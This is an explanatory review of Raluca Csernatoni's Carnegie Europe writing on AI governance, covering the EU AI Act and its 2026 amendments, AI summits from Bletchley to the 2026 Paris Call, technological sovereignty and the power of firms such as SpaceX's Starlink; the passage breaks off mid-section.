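# Raluca Csernatoni's Carnegie Europe commentaries on AI and security

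## Who Csernatoni is and what she has published at Carnegie Europe

Raluca Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. She writes about European security and defence and the new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), that are changing both. Most of her short pieces for Carnegie Europe address one of four questions: whether the European Union can write rules for AI that the rest of the world will respect, how far it can safely depend on American technology, how much power the owners of that technology should hold, and how AI affects human judgement when armies use it to choose targets.

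Besides her post at Carnegie, Csernatoni is a professor of European security and defence at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's Brussels School of Governance, according to her Carnegie Europe profile page. She is also team leader on new technologies for EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on diplomacy about conduct in cyberspace. Since 2022 she has been visiting faculty at Central European University in Vienna, which awarded her doctorate. She co-edited *Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance* (Routledge, 2020).

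EU Cyber Direct's *Raluca Csernatoni* page places her research at the intersection of international relations, critical security studies, and science and technology studies. Critical security studies examines who gets to call something a threat and what that then permits. Science and technology studies examines how institutions, politics and machines shape one another. Csernatoni (2026) uses a technical term from this background in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, when she warns Europe not to "securitize civilian life". To securitise something is to treat it as a matter of security, and so to remove it from ordinary political argument. Her commentaries are about who controls AI and who is accountable for it, and contain little about how the models work.

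Her interest in AI predates the current boom. In *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?*, written for the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, Csernatoni (2019) described the EU as trailing the United States and China and trying to lead on ethics.

### Strategic Europe and the other formats

Strategic Europe is Carnegie Europe's blog of short commentaries on European foreign and security policy, sent to subscribers every Tuesday and Thursday. When Rosa Balfour asked about the name on Carnegie Europe's podcast, Europe Inside Out, the centre's former director Jan Techau recalled that people in Brussels at the time talked mostly about "global Europe".

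A signed commentary by Csernatoni is roughly 800 to 1,100 words long and makes one argument, ending with advice. In *The Fog of AI War*, a typical example, Csernatoni (2026) opens with the old military idea of uncertainty in battle, grants that AI saves some lives, takes examples from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and closes by asking Europe to lead on rules. That length leaves little room to answer critics, so readers often have to consult her longer work or infer how she would respond to an objection.

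Carnegie also publishes longer articles by Csernatoni, separate from the blog. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni 2024) has a little over 2,000 words under separate headings and compares three international initiatives on military AI before making recommendations. Her other articles include *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), on AI summits, and *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (2021), an early treatment of a theme she has kept returning to. *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus* (Csernatoni and Mavrona 2022), also an article, is closer in length to a research paper and goes through the EU's strategies and draft laws one by one.

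A Q&A has a different job, which is to bring a longer study to people who will not read it. Csernatoni and Ülgen (2025), in *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?*, is an interview of just under 2,000 words. Sinan Ülgen, a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, had co-edited a collection on EU economic statecraft to which Csernatoni contributed a chapter on technological leadership, and put five questions to her about its subject. Because the interviewer picks the topics, she commits herself there on matters her commentaries pass over, such as whether the European Commission chose its list of critical technologies by a sound method. (She thinks it did, by and large, provided that the Commission keeps revising the list.)

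The expert response is the shortest format. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Strategic Europe published *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Changes Everything* (Balfour, Bechev and colleagues, 2022), a round-up of responses from eleven scholars. Csernatoni wrote about 300 words on whether the war would be a turning point for EU defence. She thought it might push governments towards joint weapons projects, but she also saw Europe regrouping around NATO. The blog's regular round-ups are similar. In "Judy Asks", the journalist Judy Dempsey put one question to selected experts, whose answers could be very blunt. Asked whether Central Europe was destroying EU solidarity, Bartovic replied in *Judy Asks*, "No - as you cannot destroy something that does not exist." Rym Momtaz edits a similar series, "Taking the Pulse". Such answers record what an expert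 thinks on the day but seldom have space for the reasons.

### Who pays for the work

The EU funds some of this work. Four of the pieces belong to New Tech in Review, EU Cyber Direct's collection of commentaries on emerging technology, cybersecurity, defence and norms. They are the 2022 article with Mavrona and three Strategic Europe commentaries: *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* (2024), *Europe's Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership* (2024) and *Corporate Geopolitics* (2025). EU Cyber Direct also published *Europe's Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership* on its own site. The April 2026 commentary on AI in war lacks the series label but carries the project's disclaimer, as does the January 2024 commentary. The disclaimer acknowledges the EU's financial assistance and states that the contents are "the sole responsibility of the author" and do not reflect the position of the EU or any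 other institution. The June 2026 commentary has no funding note. Carnegie adds a line to every piece stating that it takes no institutional positions on public policy.

Private money paid for other work. At the end of the July 2024 article on military AI, Carnegie Europe thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, for its support. In December 2024, Csernatoni's Carnegie Europe page still listed her as leading a research project, "The EU's Techno-Politics of AI", on a McGovern grant. That grant very probably also funded the October 2024 article on AI summits, which appeared in the same months and covers the same subject.

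Csernatoni regularly concludes that the EU should take the lead, a message that suits a project with EU funding. That is a reason to examine her recommendations more closely, but not to dismiss them. She reached the same conclusion in the article that the McGovern Foundation supported, and in the EU-funded commentary of January 2024 she openly doubted whether the EU had the influence to shape a global order for AI.

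### The EU background

Csernatoni writes her commentaries for readers who know how the EU divides its powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the single market and proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the governments of the twenty-seven member states must agree on. Most of the money for industry and innovation comes from national budgets. Csernatoni and Ülgen also discuss how enforcement of the EU's digital laws falls largely to national authorities, which differ in how willing and able they are to enforce them.

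The Commission has even less power over defence. Csernatoni and Mavrona write that the EU has no competence in defence under the treaties. This is slightly overstated, since the treaties do provide for a common security and defence policy, but governments run that policy, mostly by unanimity, and the armies and most of the spending remain national. The Commission's influence comes through its budget. It controls research programmes such as Horizon Europe, and the European Defence Fund pays for weapons that several countries develop together. Csernatoni noted in June 2026 that several governments are wary of defence projects under the Commission's direction and insist that the choice of military capabilities belongs to member states and NATO.

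Csernatoni often addresses her advice to "Europe" or "the EU", but which body could carry it out depends on the advice. The Commission can propose rules for products on the single market, while rules on how armies use AI need the agreement of national governments, which may not want them.

The AI Act is binding and sets duties according to risk. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and it became law in 2024. It bans a few practices outright. High-risk systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants, must meet requirements on safety, documentation and human oversight. Certain other systems must only be transparent, so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and most applications face no new duties. The act does not cover military uses. In her July 2024 article, Csernatoni gives the official justification,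 that national security is the sovereign responsibility of member states, and treats the resulting gap as a reason for separate rules on military AI.

Supporters of the act hoped it would shape AI well beyond Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell to the EU's large and wealthy market must follow EU rules there. If running two versions of a product costs more than applying the stricter rule everywhere, the company applies it everywhere, even in countries that have not adopted it. The most visible case, according to Tech4Humanity Lab's *The Practical Imperative of European Digital Sovereignty*, is the request to accept cookies, which now appears on websites far outside the EU. Csernatoni cautioned in January 2024 that the EU could not rely on this effect alone, because other governments were already writing their own AI rules.

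The term "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) turns up in almost everything she writes. It is the policy label for new technologies with large effects on security, such as AI, quantum computing and drones. The European Commission, in a definition that Csernatoni and Mavrona quote, reserves "disruptive" for technology that brings "a radical rather than an incremental change", at high risk and with high potential impact. In October 2023 the Commission listed ten critical technology areas and marked four as most urgent: semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology.

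Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. For example, Ukrainians have used Clearview AI's facial recognition software, best known as a police tool, to identify Russian soldiers and the dead during the war in Ukraine. General-purpose AI models make the overlap much wider. Csernatoni points out that the same model that automates office work can help an intelligence analyst or support the selection of targets. So the AI Act can cover a model when it is used in an office but not when it is used in a military headquarters, and a regulator cannot tell from the software alone which case applies.

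### The pieces in order

The table lists her short pieces for Carnegie Europe on technology and defence, with the main claim of each. It also includes an article on AI and elections. Carnegie Europe (2026) gives no date for this article, but it appeared around the start of 2025.

| Date | Piece | Format | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Aug 2021 | Csernatoni, *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* | Article | Control over key technologies has become part of the EU's search for strategic autonomy, its capacity to act on its own. |
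| 25 Feb 2022 | Balfour and colleagues, *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Changes Everything* | Expert response | The war may revive EU defence projects, while NATO remains in charge of collective defence. |
| 15 Sep 2022 | Csernatoni and Mavrona, *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus* | Article | The EU handles AI and cybersecurity in separate compartments and needs to join them up. |
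| 30 Jan 2024 | Csernatoni, *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* | Commentary | Competition between states and companies threatens responsible AI, and the EU needs a foreign policy for AI as well as a law. |
| 17 Jul 2024 | Csernatoni, *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* | Article | No global framework governs military AI, and the EU should build a coalition for one. |
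| 7 Oct 2024 | Csernatoni, *The AI Governance Arms Race* | Article | Governments must move from symbolic summits to commitments that someone can enforce. |
| 12 Dec 2024 | Csernatoni, *Europe's Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership* | Commentary | Europe's digital future cannot depend on who wins American elections. |
| Winter 2024–25 | *Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?*, in Carnegie Europe's list | Article | AI helps malicious actors to manipulate information and disrupt elections, and technical fixes alone will not stop them. |
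| 2 Jun 2025 | Csernatoni and Ülgen, *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* | Q&A | Brussels can set the direction on technology, but success depends on the member states. |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Csernatoni, *Corporate Geopolitics* | Commentary | Technology companies now rival states in influence, and democracies must make them accountable. |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Csernatoni, *The Fog of AI War* | Commentary | AI gives commanders more output than they can evaluate, which hollows out human control. |
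| 23 Jun 2026 | Csernatoni, *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* | Commentary | The EU is paying for new defence technology without having decided what it is for. |

The table may be incomplete. It is most likely to be missing answers in the blog's round-ups, because Carnegie lists instalments of "Taking the Pulse" under the editor's name rather than the contributors' names. The table also deliberately leaves out much of her other work. Carnegie Europe counted 42 items by Csernatoni in December 2024, including public events, long papers and articles for other institutes. She also appears on podcasts, including Europe Inside Out's *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?* in January 2026.

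Her work since June 2026 has consisted of long, co-authored papers. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) is about AI agents that carry out cyber operations on their own. *Assessing Information Ecosystems* (Csernatoni and Wanless, 2026) covers how governments can prepare for hybrid threats, which are hostile acts that stop short of open war. Both came out in July, and as of late November they were the newest work Carnegie listed under her name.

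## AI summits and EU rules: her case for binding commitments

Csernatoni thinks that whether the United States or China is winning the AI race is the wrong question. In January 2024, she wrote that the danger is the fear of losing, which "may irreversibly compromise" safety rules and responsible practice. She makes this point in one sentence and doesn't explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. A government that expects a rival to overtake it will hesitate to burden its own companies with tests and rules, and a company in the same position will be tempted to skip precautions, even if the rival is not actually ahead.

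Binding rules are an obvious remedy, because a company risks less by taking precautions if its competitors must take them too. EU negotiators had agreed on such rules a month earlier in the AI Act, which Csernatoni saw as a possible blueprint for other governments. She did not expect the Brussels effect alone to spread it, so she also wanted the EU to have a foreign policy for AI, with alliances abroad and a common position among its institutions and member states.

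In the same commentary, Csernatoni welcomed the Commission's plan for supercomputers and "AI Factories" to help European start-ups. She wanted the EU to compete in the AI race as well as restrain it, but she did not explain why the EU's fear of falling behind would do less harm than anyone else's. That omission became more important in 2026, when the EU postponed parts of the AI Act.

### The argument against summit pageantry

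In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, published in October 2024, Csernatoni turned to the international meetings on AI that had multiplied since the British government hosted one at Bletchley Park in 2023. "Summit pageantry" is her term for high-profile gatherings that "often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary or nonbinding commitments". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. International initiatives on AI are multiplying and overlap.
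2. Most of them are voluntary.
3. States and companies compete to write the standards, each in its own interest.
4. Voluntary norms let companies pick which ones to follow.
5. Summits should therefore launch binding international agreements, and each international body should keep to the niche that suits it.

Her list of twenty examples supports the claim that most initiatives are voluntary. It ranges from the OECD's AI principles to a Microsoft code of conduct, and she classes only three entries as laws and binding regulations: the AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and China's measures on labelling AI-generated content. The "arms race" in the title is the competition over standards. Csernatoni fears that the most influential players will dictate the rules from above, and that governments and companies will keep testing how far they can go where no rule binds them.

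Csernatoni is kinder to the early AI summits than the word "pageantry" suggests. She considers Bletchley an essential step because its declaration acknowledged the serious risks of advanced AI, particularly when a system doesn't do what people intend. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen major AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish their protocols for managing risk. She complains that neither summit led to a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. This is an odd standard, since she acknowledges that the Bletchley declaration never aimed for such an agreement, and she doesn't argue in the article that a pause would be wise. It would be fairer to ask whether the companies kept their promises.

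### Binding texts and voluntary pledges

Csernatoni's best example of a binding international agreement complicates her conclusion. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She calls it legally enforceable and a model for other regions. She also reports that it arguably sets only minimum standards, that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcing compliance, and that it is unclear whether it covers national security. Such a treaty can bind a state in law and change very little. Its effect depends on whether its duties are precise enough for someone to break them, and whether some authority can detect and punish breaches. Csernatoni would presumably agree, since she asks for "enforceable" commitments throughout, but she never says who would inspect an American or a Chinese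 company.

Her hope for a single global framework raises a similar difficulty. Early in the article she doubts that one is achievable, given cultural divides and geopolitical competition, yet in the last paragraph she asks for one. These positions do not contradict each other, but she gives no reason to think the obstacles will shrink.

Her practical proposal is more modest. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technology, the Council of Europe with human rights and the UN with unequal access to AI, and formal mechanisms would coordinate them. This would not require a single framework, but it would require restraint from states and companies that are, by her own account, competing to write the standards. Nobody has the authority to assign them limited roles, and they have little reason to keep to such roles.

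The case for voluntary commitments is mostly about timing. A treaty takes years, and a government that legislates before anyone knows which safety tests work may write the wrong ones into law. Companies can try an approach, revise it and give legislators a tested example to copy. Csernatoni partly agrees, granting that voluntary commitments play a crucial role in the early stages of regulating a technology. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a similar proposal that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July 2026. Leading developers would at first volunteer their models for safety testing by a new standards body, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had been shown to work, the arrangement could quickly become formal.

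The record since the Seoul summit partly supports both sides. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, recalls that one purpose of the summits was to get companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. More companies presented frameworks at Seoul than before, and there were further presentations around the Paris summit in 2025. The pledges therefore gave outsiders something to read and criticise. But companies write and enforce these frameworks themselves, as Ayobami (2025) objects in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and there is no mechanism to verify that they comply. It is much harder to check whether a company would hold back a dangerous model than whether it has published a framework,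 and fear of losing the race puts the most strain on the promise to hold back.

### Paris, New Delhi and Paris again

Csernatoni predicted in October 2024 that the next summit, in Paris the following February, might sideline safety in favour of business, and it did. TVC News reported that governments and companies had agreed to use the Paris summit to define "red lines", the levels of risk that would require an international response. France instead renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its scope to include innovation and economic opportunity. Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts that participating organisations had to hold their sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

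The French plans were already visible when she made the forecast, so it did not take great foresight. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

For people who wanted investment, the Paris summit had more substance than "pageantry" suggests, though it offered very little to those who wanted safety rules. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) presents the event as evidence that Europe was becoming a place to build AI as well as regulate it, and points to the French investments and to €400 million in pledges for a fund for public-interest AI.

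The closing declaration was closer to what Csernatoni had in mind. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that 58 countries had signed a call for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security, a complaint much like Csernatoni's own objection to summits. The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark told the Deccan Herald that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements to test new systems before release.

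But it is hard to see how Paris could have done that. The US would not sign even a declaration that contained no firm commitments, and The Times reported that the US had first insisted on removing any reference to existential risk. It would have been even less likely to sign a binding text. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that safety needs its own, narrower channels, in which governments with technical expertise cooperate on the most advanced models, and that any such cooperation needs American support. This is close to Csernatoni's advice about niches, but it leaves out the universal treaty.

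The theme changed at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where the EU endorsed a leaders' declaration that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits with all of humanity (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told NDTV that it was the first AI summit of this scale in the Global South. The summit went some way towards the wider participation and fairer distribution of AI's benefits that Csernatoni had asked for in 2024. But the declaration is a political statement and creates no enforceable duties.

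Meanwhile, pressure for binding limits had grown outside government. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at the leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025).

With under two months of that period left, Macron returned to the subject of safety in Paris. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The text stayed open for new endorsements, so the count varies. A day later, Government.nl's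 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

The signatories address subjects that the 2025 Paris summit had pushed aside, including the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to maintain ways of shutting them down, even during training. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration sets no deadlines, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories will only explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked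 teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

This is again summit pageantry by Csernatoni's definition, though its content is better than in 2025. Google and Meta both signed at Seoul but are absent here, a good illustration of her point that companies choose among voluntary norms. The firmest promise in the text is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so it adds little to a country's existing binding rules and has little content in countries without any.

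### The AI Act as model, asset and target

The AI Act is different because it has regulators to enforce it. Csernatoni has consistently supported it, but her reasons have changed with the politics. In January 2024 she saw the act as a possible model for the world. By October she warned that it might not set global norms, partly because China had been regulating AI too. She advised the EU to promote its approach through bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the UN.

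In December 2024, after Donald Trump's re-election, Csernatoni made an economic case for regulation. She urged the EU to use it as a competitive advantage, arguing that high standards can attract companies that value compliance. She named no company that had come to Europe for this reason, and earlier in the same commentary she listed regulatory burdens among the causes of Europe's lag in AI. RAND offers her a little support by describing European AI companies that specialise in compliance with European rules, among other things. Compliance may be a decent business for some firms, but that is far from showing that regulation helps Europe compete overall.

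Critics of the act say it does the opposite, because strict rules deter investors, slow the adoption of new models and drive talent abroad, leaving Europe more dependent on foreign technology. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, May 2025) reports that in 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States. The figures come from a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. They predate the act, so its requirements cannot have caused the gap, but anticipation of the act may have contributed, since the Commission had proposed it in 2021.

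Csernatoni replies that most AI systems face no heavy obligations under the act, and that Europe's real handicaps are a fragmented market, too few investors willing to take risks, and reliance on foreign cloud companies. This is reasonable, but some of her other replies are weaker. She attributes American dominance to "aggressive state-backed investments" rather than looser rules, which is hard to reconcile with her remark five months earlier that private capital and lax regulation drive the American model. She also suggests that the critics' argument often comes from the United States, although Draghi's report made a similar complaint from inside Europe.

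Her most important concession, later in the paper, is that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they begin. If so, showing that the act is milder than people think does not help much, because the reputation does harm even if it is undeserved. The EU would have to change what investors believe, and simplifying the rules is one way to try.

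In a June 2025 interview with Sinan Ülgen, Csernatoni tries to take a middle position on the EU's AI Act. She says the act is "more measured than its critics allege" and that some pragmatism could make it less divisive. But she also says the EU will lose credibility as a setter of standards if it dilutes the act too far, though she doesn't say how far that is. She sees the Commission's decision to drop a planned directive on civil liability for damage caused by AI as a sign that the EU is moving in that direction.

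### The changes of 2026

A year later the EU amended the act through a package of simplifications called the "digital omnibus". Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI inside other products will apply from 2 August 2028, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports. The EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban applies from December 2026 and is the newest of the nine listed on the European Commission's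 *AI Act* page.

Analysts disagree about whether this is the dilution that Csernatoni feared. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, argues that it is. Lawmakers revised the act before its key provisions had begun to apply and without a full impact assessment, and they softened a duty to ensure that people understand the AI they use. Others think that the EU changed too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), had already asked for a quick postponement, followed by a separate and deeper reform.

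On balance, the changes look more like a delay than a retreat, since the risk categories and existing bans remain. But someone whom a recruitment program unfairly rejects in the spring of 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable. The delay also fits Csernatoni's January 2024 warning uncomfortably well, because the EU postponed safety rules partly for fear of losing ground to its competitors.

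The companies that build the most powerful models did not get the same reprieve. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office can now enforce binding rules, which no AI summit has yet produced, on companies that offer these models in the EU, including several that signed at Seoul.

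## Technological sovereignty and the power of technology companies

The EU can require an American AI company to follow European rules if it sells in Europe, but it cannot make the company keep selling there or stop Washington from ordering it to leave. Csernatoni's commentaries on technological sovereignty are about this weakness and who would control the technology if Europe overcame it.

Technological sovereignty is the capacity to develop, obtain and govern key technologies without another power being able to dictate terms. Digital sovereignty usually means the same kind of control over computing power, data and networks. Strategic autonomy is the EU's broader capacity to act on its own in security and foreign policy when it has to. In 2021, Csernatoni called technological sovereignty a prerequisite for strategic autonomy, which makes sense because an army without reliable chips or satellite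 links cannot do much alone. Technological sovereignty does not require autarky, which means making everything at home. A country can import a great deal and still be technologically sovereign if it has several suppliers or could manage if one of them left.

Csernatoni noted in 2021 that people sometimes use "digital" and "technological" sovereignty interchangeably, and she does so herself. She calls the goal technological sovereignty in December 2024 and digital sovereignty in October 2025, and means much the same by both. Other experts are no more consistent. Timmers (2022), in *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe*, treats strategic autonomy as the means of protecting sovereignty, reversing Csernatoni's order. In the same month, Timmers and Csernatoni co-wrote a report on these overlapping concepts with six others (Broeders, Csernatoni and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Sovereignty*).

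Some differences between definitions of technological sovereignty affect policy. The committee report described in the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* defines it as the capacity to design, develop and scale digital technologies. That capacity requires factories and large companies. A Commission definition quoted by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, stresses the ability to decide while "remaining open and connected to global networks". Good contracts and a choice of suppliers might be enough for that. Csernatoni was closer to the committee's view in December 2024 and had moved towards the Commission's by June 2026.

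### Four lessons from Trump's re-election

*Europe's Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership* appeared five weeks after Trump won the 2024 election. In it, Csernatoni argues that the EU must secure technological sovereignty or remain dependent on technology that foreigners control. She considers this dependence a security risk, because the US government can restrict exports and the owner of a platform such as X can misuse it. She therefore says Europe needs its own digital platforms and infrastructure, including large data centres. She also argues that Europe should use regulation as a competitive advantage and not copy the American model, which she blames for disinformation, social division and job insecurity.

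The warning about security has held up best. Csernatoni was right that Europe's digital future should not depend on American elections, but the risk would have remained even if Trump had lost. *Get over your X*, a policy brief by Giorgos Verdi for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, recalls that Joe Biden limited how many advanced AI chips some EU countries could import. He did this in his last weeks as president to keep chips from leaking to China, and the affected countries could not negotiate an exemption. Trump's administration later dropped the rule.

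Her advice to build European platforms is harder to reconcile with her confidence in regulation. She accepts the Draghi report's finding that regulatory burdens contribute to Europe's lag. A new cloud company has to pay for compliance before it has many customers, while Microsoft or Google can spread the cost over millions of them. Strict rules can therefore protect the companies she wants Europe to rely on less.

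The conflict is smaller when one looks at particular rules, because while some make it expensive to enter a market, others make it cheaper for customers to leave a dominant supplier. ECFR wants the EU to ban the fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving their data elsewhere. It also wants the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, to stop the biggest cloud providers from tying their services together. Rules like these would help European competitors. Csernatoni mentions antitrust enforcement in passing, but the rules she presents as an asset cover human rights, privacy, AI ethics, inclusion and sustainability, and mostly serve other purposes.

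She also cites Draghi for the view that chasing American technological prowess regardless of the consequences might do more harm than good. This is a strained use of his report, which is best known for urging Europe to close its innovation gap with the United States and China. But people on every side of this debate cite Draghi. ECFR quotes his judgement that the European cloud market is "largely lost" to American companies as a reason to build alternatives. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, cites his support for partnerships between European cloud companies and the large American ones.

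CEPA recommends "digital pragmatism", which rejects the choice that Csernatoni posed in 2024. Europe would use American cloud services under strict European data rules, work with foreign chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC to build factories in Europe, and invest in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. CEPA argues that a clean break would delay modernisation and raise costs. That is very likely true, but data rules do little to reduce the risk of a cut-off. ECFR notes that American export controls can reach beyond American territory, and that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities request data stored abroad. Microsoft has promised to go to court if Washington orders it to shut down its European cloud services. That is somewhat reassuring, but its customers might be without the service until the court ruled.

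### Obstacles inside the EU

In their June 2025 interview, Csernatoni and Ülgen discussed why the EU's twenty-seven governments find it hard to pursue technological sovereignty together. France and Germany support joint projects in principle but protect their national champions, the big domestic companies they hope will compete abroad. Smaller countries worry that a single plan from Brussels would favour those companies. National authorities enforce digital laws unevenly, and Poland, for example, has been reluctant about EU rules on online content. Some eastern and Baltic members would rather stay aligned with American standards because they still see Washington as a vital security partner.

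Money alone will not remove that last obstacle. A government that borders Russia may reasonably think that relying on American cloud services is less dangerous than offending the United States, whose troops protect it. Csernatoni reports this position without saying why such a government should change its mind. ECFR gives a tactical answer, which is that the EU should build its alternatives without talking much about dependence on America, and offer Washington concessions where necessary.

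In the interview, Csernatoni acknowledges that pursuing independence could hurt European quantum computing, because American companies lead the field and European projects often depend on their hardware and expertise. A dispute over AI rules could lead American investors to back fewer European quantum start-ups and could slow joint research. She recommends more investment within Europe, together with agreements that keep research and talent moving across the Atlantic. This position is more moderate than the stark choice she presented six months earlier.

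Ülgen also asked her about the Commission's ten critical technology areas. Csernatoni thinks the selection criteria are sensible: how disruptive a technology might be, whether it has both civilian and military uses, how much Europe depends on foreign suppliers for it, and how easily it could be misused. She considers a broad list prudent and wants it reviewed regularly, since research on battery materials or neurotechnology could become strategically important within a few years. But a list of ten broad areas, even with four marked as most urgent, does not settle what governments should fund first. ECFR instead selects areas where Europe is weak and another country could do serious harm by cutting off supply, and its choices are space, chips, cloud computing and AI. ECFR's test seems better for deciding what to build now because it identifies services that Europeans already rely on, such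 as the cloud, which more than half of European businesses used in 2024.

### Companies that share power with states

In *Corporate Geopolitics* (October 2025), Csernatoni turns from dependence on a country to dependence on companies. Traditional international relations theory assigns sovereignty only to states, but a few companies now own satellites, data and computing services that governments need, even in war. She argues that governments still make the laws but often govern through these companies, whose internal rules on speech, data or access can matter as much as national law. She calls this a hybrid form of sovereignty. It is a problem for democracy because company executives make decisions that affect people who did not elect them.

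Her main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk provided it to Ukraine within days of Russia's 2022 invasion, and it became vital for battlefield communications and coordination. Months later, she writes, Musk "declined to maintain satellite service for a Ukrainian drone mission".

"Maintain" is the wrong word, because coverage near Crimea was not active, although the Ukrainians thought it was, and Musk refused their request to turn it on. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which spread the story, originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet, but Isaacson soon corrected this. Refusing to extend a service is less drastic than cutting it off during an attack. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive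 in the Kherson region in 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Even in the corrected version, a businessman decided whether an army could carry out an operation, so the example still supports Csernatoni's point about unelected power. It is weaker evidence that companies rival states. According to ECFR, American officials later used Starlink to put pressure on Ukraine, threatening to cut off its access unless Kyiv agreed to a minerals deal. ECFR concludes that American technology companies will always be weaker than a determined administration, since they must obey American law and their owners can suffer for opposing the president. Csernatoni's own example of China's crackdown on Alibaba also shows a government's power over a company. Companies have much more freedom when their home government has no rule or no wish to intervene.

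Outsiders cannot always tell whether a government or a technology company made a decision. After Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the prosecutor lost access to his email account. CEPA reports allegations that Microsoft helped turn it off. Microsoft's president said the company had not stopped serving the court, and neither side would explain how the prosecutor was disconnected.

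The effect on a European government is much the same, since it controls neither Musk nor the White House. But the difference affects the remedy, because an understanding with a company offers little protection against an order from that company's government.

### What democratising technology would require

Csernatoni proposes four remedies. Some countries have appointed ambassadors to the technology industry, and she wants these contacts to grow into structured partnerships that settle in advance when a company will provide or withdraw a critical service. This is sensible and cheap. A clear agreement on coverage would have prevented Ukraine's mistake about Crimea, although it would not have obliged Musk to grant Ukraine's request. She also wants international norms on what technology companies owe to others in wartime, which would face the same enforcement problem as the declarations at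 AI summits.

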